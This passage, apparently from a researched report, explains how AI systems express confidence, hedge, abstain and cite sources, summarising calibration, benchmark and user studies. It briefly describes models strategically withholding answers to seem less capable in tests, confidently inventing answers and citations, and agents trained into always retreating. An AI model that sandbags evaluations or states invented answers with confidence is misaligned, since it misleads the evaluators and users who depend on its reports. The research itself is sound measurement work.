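where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer stated at 90% earns 0.99, and a wrong one stated at 90% loses 0.81.

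A model gains nothing from this reward by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence, even though that would be perfectly calibrated. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². Stating the honest number is again the best choice, and it earns p², which grows with the chance of being right. With honest confidence, an answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average, while a deliberately wrong one earns 0.

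Some proper scoring rules can give a model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose. Under the logarithmic rule, which penalizes a wrong answer by the logarithm of the probability the model gave to being wrong, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn about −0.19 on average, which is less than a deliberately wrong answer could earn.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer with evidence missing. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other question sets covering trivia, common sense, mathematics and science.

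| Source of the confidence | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUC | Other tasks ECE | Other tasks AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number stated after ordinary training | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Internal probabilities after ordinary training | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| A second model trained to judge the answers | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Number stated after RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

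The improvement came with only a small loss of accuracy on HotpotQA, where the ordinary model was right 63.0% of the time and the RLCR model 62.1%. On the other tasks the RLCR model was slightly more accurate. The ordinary model's ECE of 0.37 equals its error rate, as expected from a model that states about 100% confidence in nearly every answer.

On HotpotQA, though, the ordinary model's internal probabilities ranked the answers slightly better than RLCR did. The model already had much of the information needed to separate right answers from wrong ones, and relabeling its probabilities might have fixed its calibration there. RLCR's advantage is clearer on unfamiliar tasks, and it states its confidence as a number that any user can read. Its ECE on those tasks was still 0.21, which means that its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average.

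A later study had less success with the same reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applied RLCR to a newer model, Qwen3-8B, using mathematics problems. The model's ECE fell during training, but its AUC didn't rise. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

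They attribute this to the confidence levels the model states before training. At that point, Qwen3-8B and two other models put fewer than 5% of their answers below 50% confidence. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model tries, and it pushes the model toward or away from each confidence level in proportion to how often the model states that level. A model that almost never states 30% will therefore almost never learn that 30% would have scored better. It can still reduce its ECE by replacing one high number with a slightly lower one for right and wrong answers alike, which is much like relabeling.

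The difference between the two studies may come partly from the questions. A model can detect that a HotpotQA question lacks a paragraph it needs, while a mathematics problem has no such obvious sign that an answer is likely to be wrong. But RLCR's AUC also held up on tasks with no evidence removed, so the choice of starting model probably matters too.

Wang and colleagues add a preliminary stage that teaches the model to use the whole range of confidence. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and that answer's result. If 60% of the attempts at a question succeed, the right answers get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%. The model then trains on equal numbers of answers at each target, learning confidence from all of them but reasoning only from the right ones. On 16 benchmarks, adding this stage improved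 both calibration and discrimination for five reinforcement-learning methods, while accuracy stayed comparable.

Other researchers have changed the reward. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses a reward that only requires confidence scores to rank the answers, so it aims directly at discrimination. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier penalty but has the model state its confidence in both its reasoning and its answer. The RLCR experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the gains might differ in the much bigger models that companies sell.

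### How much the wording gives away

Most people never ask a chatbot for a percentage, so they can judge its confidence only from its wording. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) examined how much that wording reveals about a model's errors. They asked five models with downloadable weights, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with a key detail missing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

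The models hedged only 24.7% of their wrong answers, compared with 11.1% of their right ones, and the wording separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of only 0.56. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, and unhedged answers were wrong 40.2% of the time. These figures imply that a reviewer who checked only the hedged answers would read about one answer in six and find about a quarter of the mistakes, whereas checking the same number of answers at random would find about a sixth of them.

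Missing details in a question made little difference to how the model worded its answers. The model hedged in 27.3% of its wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of its wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that isn't statistically significant. Only 5.7% of its attempted answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing context or stated what the model had assumed.

The 75.3% figure includes some answers with a mild qualification, because the raters counted phrases such as "I think" and "might" as hedges but put "likely" and "generally" in a middle category with plain statements. Only 2.1% of the wrong answers used emphatic words such as "definitely". The researchers turned the models' reasoning off or down to its lowest setting and asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging. They tested no closed commercial models, but the results were fairly similar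 across the five models, with 61% to 83% of wrong answers unhedged.

Part of the trouble may be that models struggle to put probabilities into words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models sets of numerical predictions and asked them to describe both each prediction and its uncertainty, using one of seven phrases from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually chose the same phrase when they saw the same numbers again, but their phrases didn't reliably follow the order of the numbers, especially for uncertainty. Giving them the exact summary figures didn't solve the problem. Most of the models were small, but one was GPT-5.4, a large commercial model. Models also lost points for using only part of the scale, so the score reflects a narrow vocabulary as well as real contradictions.

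A separate rewriting step can do better. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) starts with a calibrated confidence score and rewrites the answer to match it. When other AI models rated how confident the rewritten answers sounded, their ratings had a correlation above 0.9 with the original scores. People might interpret the wording differently, and even wording that matches the score can't identify mistakes any better than the score itself.

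Sometimes a reader needs a specific condition more than a general expression of doubt. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff scored answers to 22 questions, partly on whether the chatbot communicated uncertainty and acknowledged its limits. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind some of the more sensitive civic questions. But chatbots sometimes gave outdated information as current, and several described rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A reader in Scotland who is given the English rule would get more help from "This applies in England" than from "This is probably right", because they would know to look up the Scottish rule.

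### What people do with the signal

Better statements of confidence would help little if people ignored or misread them, and there is some evidence that people do misread them. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with a model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

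The same words can also have different effects in different languages. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese, and tested them in that language and in English. Participants saw a hard geography question and only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...", then chose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up. When the opening was strongly confident, they relied on the AI 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

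Japanese speakers hedge more in ordinary conversation, and the models also hedged more when they wrote in Japanese. But participants were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on one in English, so the extra hedging gave Japanese readers less protection than it should have. A developer who tunes a chatbot's hedges on English speakers could therefore misjudge how speakers of other languages will respond to them.

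Rathi and colleagues combine these results with how often the models were wrong when they sounded certain. On a multiple-choice test, GPT-4o's confident answers were wrong 11% of the time in English and 15% in Japanese. Multiplying by the rates of reliance, they estimate that people would accept a confidently worded wrong answer 7% of the time in English and 12% in Japanese. But relying on answers that are right 89% of the time may be sensible when the alternative is to search for each one. The estimate is more worrying for the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose confident answers in Japanese were wrong 70% of the time.

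Poelitz and colleagues tested whether hedges help people catch individual mistakes. They showed 210 people in Britain recorded exchanges from the puzzle task and asked whether they would accept the AI's latest move. Each participant saw one of five versions of the exchanges. The AI had picked the right piece about 36% of the time in this part of the task.

| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
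|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message plus a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description, with the researchers placing hedges on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The description, with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the AI's board | 65% | 30% |

With the original messages, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all. A precise description helped considerably, because they could compare it with what they had asked for. Hedges placed by researchers who knew the right answers helped further. Acceptance of the wrong moves that carried one of these hedges fell from 59% to 34%, which was statistically significant, while acceptance of right moves fell from 79% to 74%, which wasn't.

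No real system can identify which of its moves are wrong, so the researchers also placed hedges wherever the AI reported high uncertainty. On wrong moves with these hedges, acceptance fell from 57% to 41%, which wasn't statistically significant. On right moves hedged by mistake, it fell from 87% to 49%, a difference the researchers described but didn't test. Across all right moves, acceptance fell by 18 points, which also wasn't significant (p = 0.09). The evidence that misplaced hedges put people off good answers is therefore only suggestive. However, people separated right moves from wrong ones significantly better when hedges were based on which moves were wrong than when they were based on the AI's reported uncertainty.

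The AI's hedges were a very weak signal of which moves were wrong. About 69% of them fell on wrong moves, but about 64% of all moves were wrong, so random hedges would have done nearly as well. People did respond to the hedges, rating the AI as much less confident when it hedged, but following them more closely wouldn't have helped much. People accepted 62% of the wrong moves without a hedge and 56% of those with one, perhaps because they took the absence of a hedge as reassurance, though the difference is small and untested.

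Showing people an AI's confidence as a number doesn't automatically improve their decisions. Poelitz and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people sensibly accepted an AI's recommendations more often when its confidence was high, but made no better decisions because they too struggled with the cases where the AI was unsure. A low-confidence warning helps only people who can use their own knowledge or look up the answer.

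Feedback seems to matter more than the format. In another study they describe, by Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), people's acceptance of an AI's answers depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on the AI's stated confidence. That fits the dot experiments, in which immediate feedback helped people learn to discount an overconfident AI. An office could give its reviewers similar feedback by recording how often answers at each confidence level turn out to be wrong. It would have to check some of the confident answers too, to find out how often those are wrong.

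## Declining to answer

A system that gives an answer with 20% confidence has still given an answer, and some people will use it. In the puzzle experiment, people accepted many of the wrong moves that came with a hedge. If the system abstains, they have no answer to accept. When a tax chatbot says "I don't know" because its answer would probably be wrong, the bookkeeper has to look the rule up but can't file a wrong answer from the chatbot.

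### Reasons for not answering

In a safety refusal, a model declines a question it may be able to answer because the answer might help someone do harm. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of the biology and cybersecurity questions that the testing company Vals AI gave it. A user can't tell from those refusals whether the model knew the answers. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included answers an older model gave in its place and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Researchers also test safety refusals separately from other refusals, as *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) does with one set of harmful requests and another of unanswerable questions.

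A request for clarification is closer to honest abstention, but the user can often answer it in seconds. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who has a prescription for 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give. The model should ask for the dog's weight.

A vague answer is less useful than declining to answer. "Deductions depend on your circumstances" is true of every taxpayer, but it doesn't tell the bookkeeper that the chatbot can't answer the question.

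A model may withhold an answer it has, perhaps to seem less capable in a test. This strategic silence is the hardest case to detect because it looks exactly like honest abstention. One way to check for it is to make the model guess at the questions it declined and see how often it is right.

### When a guess is worth the risk

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points, and abstaining earns nothing. If an answer has a chance p of being right, giving it earns p − (1 − p)L on average. That is more than zero only when

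p > L/(1 + L).

If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and declining scores 0, the system should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75% when a wrong answer loses 3 points and to 90% when it loses 9.

Suppose a system knows 60 of the answers on a 100-question test and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. If it guesses, it gets about 70 right and 30 wrong. If it abstains on those 40, it gets 60 right and none wrong.

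| Cost of a wrong answer | Chance of being right needed to answer | Score if it guesses | Score if it abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 0% | 70 | 60 |
| 1/3 | Above 25% | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | Above 50% | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | Above 75% | −20 | 60 |

Suppose a system has a 25% chance of answering each question correctly, and a correct answer earns one point while abstaining earns zero. Guessing scores higher than abstaining if only accuracy counts, but lower on average if each mistake loses more than a third of a point. The system also needs a reasonable estimate of its chance of being right. If it estimates 80% when the true chance is 25%, it will guess every time, even when a mistake loses three points.

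### Why models learn to guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a preprint by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology, traces the habit of guessing to two stages of a model's development. A version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The researchers use "hallucinations" to mean plausible falsehoods that a model states with confidence.

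In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. The model can also be used to crudely classify statements, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice its error rate at this classification. Models rarely make spelling errors because spelling follows patterns they can learn, but they can't tell a true birthday they have never seen from a false one because birthdays follow no such pattern.

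The proof also gives a rough estimate of how often this happens. Alan Turing showed that the share of observations seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a model that has just finished this stage should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It will rarely make mistakes about national capitals, which appear often. The result holds even if the training text has no errors and includes plenty of examples of people saying "I don't know".

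This bound doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. It assumes that the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text, and later training can break that match by teaching the model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have too little reason to do this, because the tests they care about most give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. With no penalty for mistakes, the threshold for answering is zero, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

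"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential tests from four leaderboards, including the software test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Under its grading instructions, "I don't know" would probably still get only 3 or 4 points out of 10, because it doesn't help the user, while a fair response with some hallucinations could get 5 or 6.

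The results for two OpenAI models show how much an accuracy score can leave out. Kalai and colleagues tested both models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which is the score when each wrong answer loses 1 point.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
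| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

o4-mini's accuracy is 4.6 percentage points higher, but it makes nearly four times as many mistakes. A penalty of less than a tenth of a point per mistake would be enough to reverse the ranking.

When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose 5.8 points to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. GPT-5-mini answered nearly all the questions it had previously declined, and the size of the gain implies that only about 9% of those extra answers were right. It had evidently been withholding answers that were nearly all wrong, as a model that abstains honestly should.

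### Telling the model how mistakes count

Kalai and colleagues propose including the scoring rule with each question, which they call an open rubric. For example, a note might explain that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a right answer and a mistake earns nothing. The model then does best by answering only when it is more than 75% sure, the same as under a penalty of 3 points. Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in statistics and school exams. But most AI tests that use them leave them out of the instructions, so the model can't adjust how much it guesses.

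The researchers tested a simple way of reducing hallucinations to see whether open rubrics would change developers' incentives. A model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges that its answers disagree. Disagreement is often a sign of guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports, for example, that a popular chatbot gave three different titles for Kalai's doctoral dissertation, all wrong.

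They ran this check on the SimpleQA questions with four leading models of the time. Each cell below shows the score without the check and then with it. A perfect score is 1.

| | Rubric not stated, no penalty | Rubric not stated, penalty of 1 | Rubric stated, no penalty | Rubric stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
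| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers ordinary accuracy (the first column) for every model, so a developer who looked only at that column would reject it. Based on the first two columns, the check also cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of the questions to 14%, while lowering its accuracy by 7 points. Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%.

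With open rubrics, the check improved every score. But the result in the third column is partly due to the design. Because that rubric tells the model never to abstain, the researchers replaced the check with one that picks the better of the two answers. This would be expected to improve accuracy, so the column doesn't show that abstaining no longer lowers accuracy.

The models also responded too weakly to the stated penalties. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero without the check, so declining every question would have scored higher. A test can reveal this overconfidence without fixing it. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely tell a chatbot how serious a mistake would be. A model that abstains well when it is given the scoring rule may still misjudge the stakes when a dog owner asks about a dose.

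### How much a model knows and how often it admits ignorance

Some newer tests do penalize wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, introduced one in *AA-Omniscience*. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. The main score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so it runs from −100 to 100, and a model that declines every question scores 0. The test is one of nine that make up the company's overall ranking of models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Guessing can therefore now lower a model's standing on a prominent leaderboard, which was hardly possible on those that Kalai and colleagues surveyed.

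Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is a model's wrong answers as a share of all the questions it didn't get right, including those it answered partially or declined. A model that gets 80 questions in 100 right, gets 10 wrong and declines 10 has a hallucination rate of 50%. A model that gets 10 right, gets 9 wrong and declines 81 has a rate of 10%. Nearly half the answers the second model gives are wrong, compared with one in nine for the first, even though the second looks far more trustworthy on this measure.

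A model can score well on accuracy but poorly on declining to answer, or the reverse. When Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place on a reliability benchmark in November 2025, its hallucination rate was 88%, the same as its predecessor's, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. It answered more questions correctly than that predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was no more likely to decline the ones it couldn't. The previous leader, Claude 4.1 Opus, had led with only 36% accuracy because it had one of the lowest hallucination rates.

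A year later, the most accurate model still often answers wrongly instead of abstaining. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first in both accuracy (79%) and the main score (67). The gap between those figures means that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had 67% accuracy and a score of 43 in Artificial Analysis' earlier results, so it answered about 24% wrongly. The newer test leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the improvement is probably real. But it comes mostly from answering more questions correctly, not from abstaining more.

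Two of Google's Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each, so Google has evidently found a way to make its models abstain much more often. LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, is third at 8%. On the earlier version of the test, an even smaller model had the lowest rate, at 1%. Small models know few obscure facts, so they presumably get such rates by declining most of the questions. A buyer should look at the hallucination rate and the accuracy together.

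The share of given answers that are wrong is the more useful number for a person checking the work. For Fable 5.2, it is about 13%, or 12 in every 91 answers. The reviewer can skip the declined questions, but the abstentions don't help them find those 12 wrong answers.

### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

The questions in AA-Omniscience have answers. In real use, people also ask questions that nobody could answer as worded, because the questions leave out a detail or assume something false. AbstentionBench covers more than 35,000 of these from 20 datasets. A response counts as abstaining if the model says it doesn't know, but also if it asks for more information, points out the problem or gives only a partial answer.

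Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-4o and o1. The share of unanswerable questions the models declined to answer ranged from nearly all on one dataset to almost none on a medical one. Larger versions of Meta's Llama models did hardly any better than smaller ones.

Most surprisingly, training models to write out a long chain of thought before they answer reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where this training is supposed to help most. The researchers measured this by comparing two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Giving one of the reasoning models more room to reason made its answers to ordinary questions more accurate, but it abstained no more often on unanswerable ones, and sometimes less. The model often expressed doubt in its reasoning and then gave a definite answer anyway. Another language model graded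 the answers and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models may not mean much.

Those models are now old, but more recent work on open models suggests the same. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions from six model families. The ordinary versions were better at abstaining than at answering, while the reasoning versions were better at answering. Within the first quarter of their reasoning, the reasoning versions typically had enough to identify the missing information, but they carried on.

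The models also abstained less reliably than people did. That comparison somewhat favors the people, because they first saw examples of unanswerable questions and then chose between two buttons, one labeled "Not definitively answerable". The models had to bring up the problem themselves, although their instructions warned that information might be missing.

*AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) gives an example of a model that notices a question is missing a necessary fact but answers anyway. The question asks for the price of a 36-minute payphone call and says that the rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but it doesn't give the initial rate. The model notices the gap within a few sentences. It then assumes a rate, repeats the same reasoning for thousands of words and states an exact price. When Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, identified a missing fact, it still invented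 an answer more than 40% of the time.

If the model already detects that a question lacks information, it may need very little training to abstain. Li and Gu gave a copy of the model a two-sentence instruction to answer if the question contained enough information and to abstain otherwise. They then trained the original, without the instruction, to imitate the copy on the payphone problem alone, and ten small updates were enough.

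| Qwen3-4B | Abstains on unanswerable questions | Answers answerable questions correctly | Declines answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| With the instruction | 74.8% | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| After training on one problem | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% |

The gains carried over to history and graduate-level science. When Li and Gu put the initial rate back into the payphone problem and trained on that version, abstention didn't improve, so the gains depended on the missing fact. They also depended on the choice of problem, since two of the other unanswerable problems they tried produced almost no gain. An 8-billion-parameter model improved about as much as Qwen3-4B, but a 1.7-billion-parameter one improved much less and did better with the instruction alone.

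### The costs of abstaining too often

The rise in wrongly declined questions from 0% to 3.2% would matter more in most offices than in Li and Gu's test, because more than half of the test questions were unanswerable and most offices would see far fewer. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 questions an office asks are unanswerable. At the rates in the table, the trained model would invent about 20 fewer answers than the unchanged one, but it would also give about 33 fewer right answers. Using the trained model would be worthwhile only if an invented answer does about twice as much harm as a right one does good. The instruction alone would prevent about 14 inventions and lose only about 3 right answers, so this office should use the instruction instead.

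Training for abstention can also go badly wrong. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a model 1 point for success, nothing for an error, and an amount in between for choosing a safe fallback. In one experiment, a small AI agent could try to get through a maze or retreat to a safe square that was easy to reach. With a standard training method, the agent soon retreated every time if the fallback reward was 0.3 or more, but almost never retreated if it was 0.1.

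The trouble starts early, when the agent rarely gets through the maze and retreating pays better. Once it retreats nearly every time, it has almost no successes left to learn from. Arora and colleagues changed the training objective to

(1 − c) log P(success) + c log P(no error),

where c sets how cautious the model should be. As success becomes very unlikely, the first term falls without limit, so training keeps pushing the model to try. On AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, the most cautious setting cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% while success fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

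That is a large reduction in errors, but the model was already weak at these problems. The figures imply that in its cautious mode it answered at most 27% of them and got at most 18% right, so at least a third of the answers it gave were wrong. A student who wanted help with the competition would get no answer to most problems and would have to check the answers to the rest.

How much an abstention is worth depends on what happens next. So far the rule has assumed that declining earns nothing. If it is worth v points instead, the system should answer only when

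p > (L + v)/(1 + L).

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a mistake loses 3, and declining scores 0. Answering is then worthwhile only when the AI is more than 75% confident. If a competent person takes over when the AI declines, and the result is worth half a point after paying for their time, the threshold rises to 87.5%. If nobody is available and leaving the question open loses a point, the threshold falls to 50%.

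An airline might face the second case if it canceled a flight at midnight and left an unattended agent to rebook the passengers. The agent may be unsure which of two replacement flights a passenger would prefer, but both could be full by the time staff arrive. A guess that is fairly likely to be right is better than no booking, particularly if the passenger can change it in the morning.

Mistakes can also do more harm when nobody is around to catch them. If a wrong booking lost 9 points instead of 3, the threshold would be 80%, even with the point lost for leaving the passenger without a seat. An AI working alone can therefore have reason to guess more often or less often, depending on whether delay or error does more harm.

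An agent can also do damage by stopping partway through a task. If it has canceled a passenger's old booking but not made the new one, saying "I don't know" leaves the passenger worse off than before. Arora and colleagues suggest fallbacks such as undoing the changes, telling the user or handing the task to another model. Undoing the changes doesn't require a person on hand, but it works only if the agent can still get the old seat back.

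## Citations a reader can check

When a chatbot answers a bookkeeper's tax question, it can link to a source for the bookkeeper to check. How much the link helps depends on whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, whether the chatbot used it to produce the answer, and how long these things take to check.

A citation can pass one test and fail the next. Suppose a chatbot says a freelancer can deduct part of the rent and cites a court ruling. If no court issued that ruling, the citation is worthless. Courts have penalized lawyers for filing made-up citations.

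A cited source can be real and still not support the claim. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) gives an example in which an AI search engine wrote that the James Webb Space Telescope had captured the first direct image of an exoplanet, a planet outside the solar system. The search engine cited a real NASA page, but that page was about the first time researchers had used the telescope to confirm that an exoplanet exists.

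A source can also support an answer that didn't come from it. The chatbot might produce the deduction rule from what it learned in training, then search for a page that agrees. This hardly matters if the bookkeeper only wants to confirm the rule, but it matters a good deal if nine other pages disagreed, because a bookkeeper who assumes the chatbot worked from the cited page won't suspect that the others exist. Researchers call this a question of faithfulness, and it also arises with a model's reasoning.

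Finally, the answer may really have come from a source that supports it, but the source is a 300-page guide and the chatbot doesn't give the page number. The bookkeeper could spend an hour confirming one sentence.

### Invented sources are becoming rarer

In 2023, William Walters and Esther Wilder asked two OpenAI models for short literature reviews on 42 topics and tried to find all 636 works that the models cited. They couldn't verify that 55% of the works cited by GPT-3.5 and 18% of those cited by GPT-4 existed, according to Meiklejohn, in *Science at LLM Speed*. In *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, Chelli and Ruetsch-Chelli (2024) reported that 29% of GPT-4's references and 91% of Google Bard's on medical topics were invented. They used a broader definition, which counted a reference as invented if any two of its title, first author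 and year were wrong.

The newest models do far better. In November 2026, Queen and Zou (2026) reran the Walters and Wilder prompts at Stanford University for *The shelf life of LLM findings*. Recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, rarely invented citations, though some others still did. Turner (2026), in a commentary also titled *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, interprets the results as showing that the leading models' rate of invented citations is at or near zero.

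Queen and Zou retested 50 widely cited findings about language models, including the finding that they invent citations, on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They counted a finding as expired if at most a fifth of the original effect remained. By that standard, 44% of the findings had expired, and the one about citations was among them. Two related weaknesses had shrunk but not disappeared: models still invented names of software packages and made things up on niche subjects.

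Invented references have become much more common in published research. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 invented ones appeared in 2025 alone. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University described a separate count in an interview with Lin (2026), *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. His team found about 4 invented references per 10,000 biomedical papers in 2023 and 56.9 per 10,000 in early 2026. The papers had about 50 references each, so the later figure is roughly one reference in 9,000. When Topaz's team checked, 98.4% of the affected papers carried no correction or retraction.

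These counts are consistent with the Stanford result. According to Topaz, biomedical papers take 100 to 200 days to go from submission to publication, so papers published in early 2026 reflect the models of 2025. Many researchers presumably also use cheaper models than the top-ranked ones. People can also copy bad references from each other. Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, traced one nonexistent work to papers dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The nonexistent work had an entry in Google Scholar, which creates entries for works that other papers cite, so a search hit doesn't prove that a source is real.

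AI search tools usually cite web pages, and software can check whether those exist. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested 53,090 links from ten systems, most of them models from 2024 and 2025. Between 5% and 18% of each system's links didn't work. Between 3% and 13% also had no record in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, which suggests that the pages never existed. (A real page that the archive never saved would count as invented too.)

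Some of the systems were deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. Rao and colleagues found that 10.7% of the agents' links were apparently invented, compared with 4.8% for ordinary models with a search tool. But this comparison is mostly evidence about Google's agent, one of only two tested, which supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' links and had a rate of 13.3%. The rate for OpenAI's agent was 3.5%, lower than for most of the ordinary models.

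The dead links are also a rare clue to where answers come from. About 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's agent led to pages that had once existed, as expected if it had found them through a slightly outdated search index. None of the dead links from four of OpenAI's ordinary search models led to pages that had ever existed. Rao and colleagues suggest that those models may have generated some addresses without taking them from search results, but the evidence is thin because the four models had only about 110 dead links in total.

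Dead links are easy to fix. The researchers wrote a link checker in 83 lines of code and let three models use it to correct their own citations. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But a model can pass this check by citing any page that loads, even one that doesn't support the claim.

### Citation recall and precision

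Researchers usually measure support with two numbers that Liu and colleagues defined. Citation recall is the share of an answer's claims that its citations fully support. If an answer makes ten claims and its citations fully support seven, recall is 70%. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. If the same answer has 12 citations and nine support their claims, precision is 75%. A reader who followed every link could confirm seven of the claims, but about one link in four would not help.

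Either recall or precision can be high while the other is low. An answer that cited every page on the web after every sentence would have high recall but low precision, because nearly all its citations would be irrelevant. An answer with ten claims and a single good citation would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%.

A claim sometimes needs two sources to support it. If a sentence says that cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol, one source may support the part about heart health and another the part about cholesterol. Liu and colleagues count both as good citations because together they support the whole sentence.

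Neither number measures truth. A chatbot that repeats a wrong deduction limit from an accountant's blog and cites the blog scores perfectly on both. A true claim with no source lowers recall.

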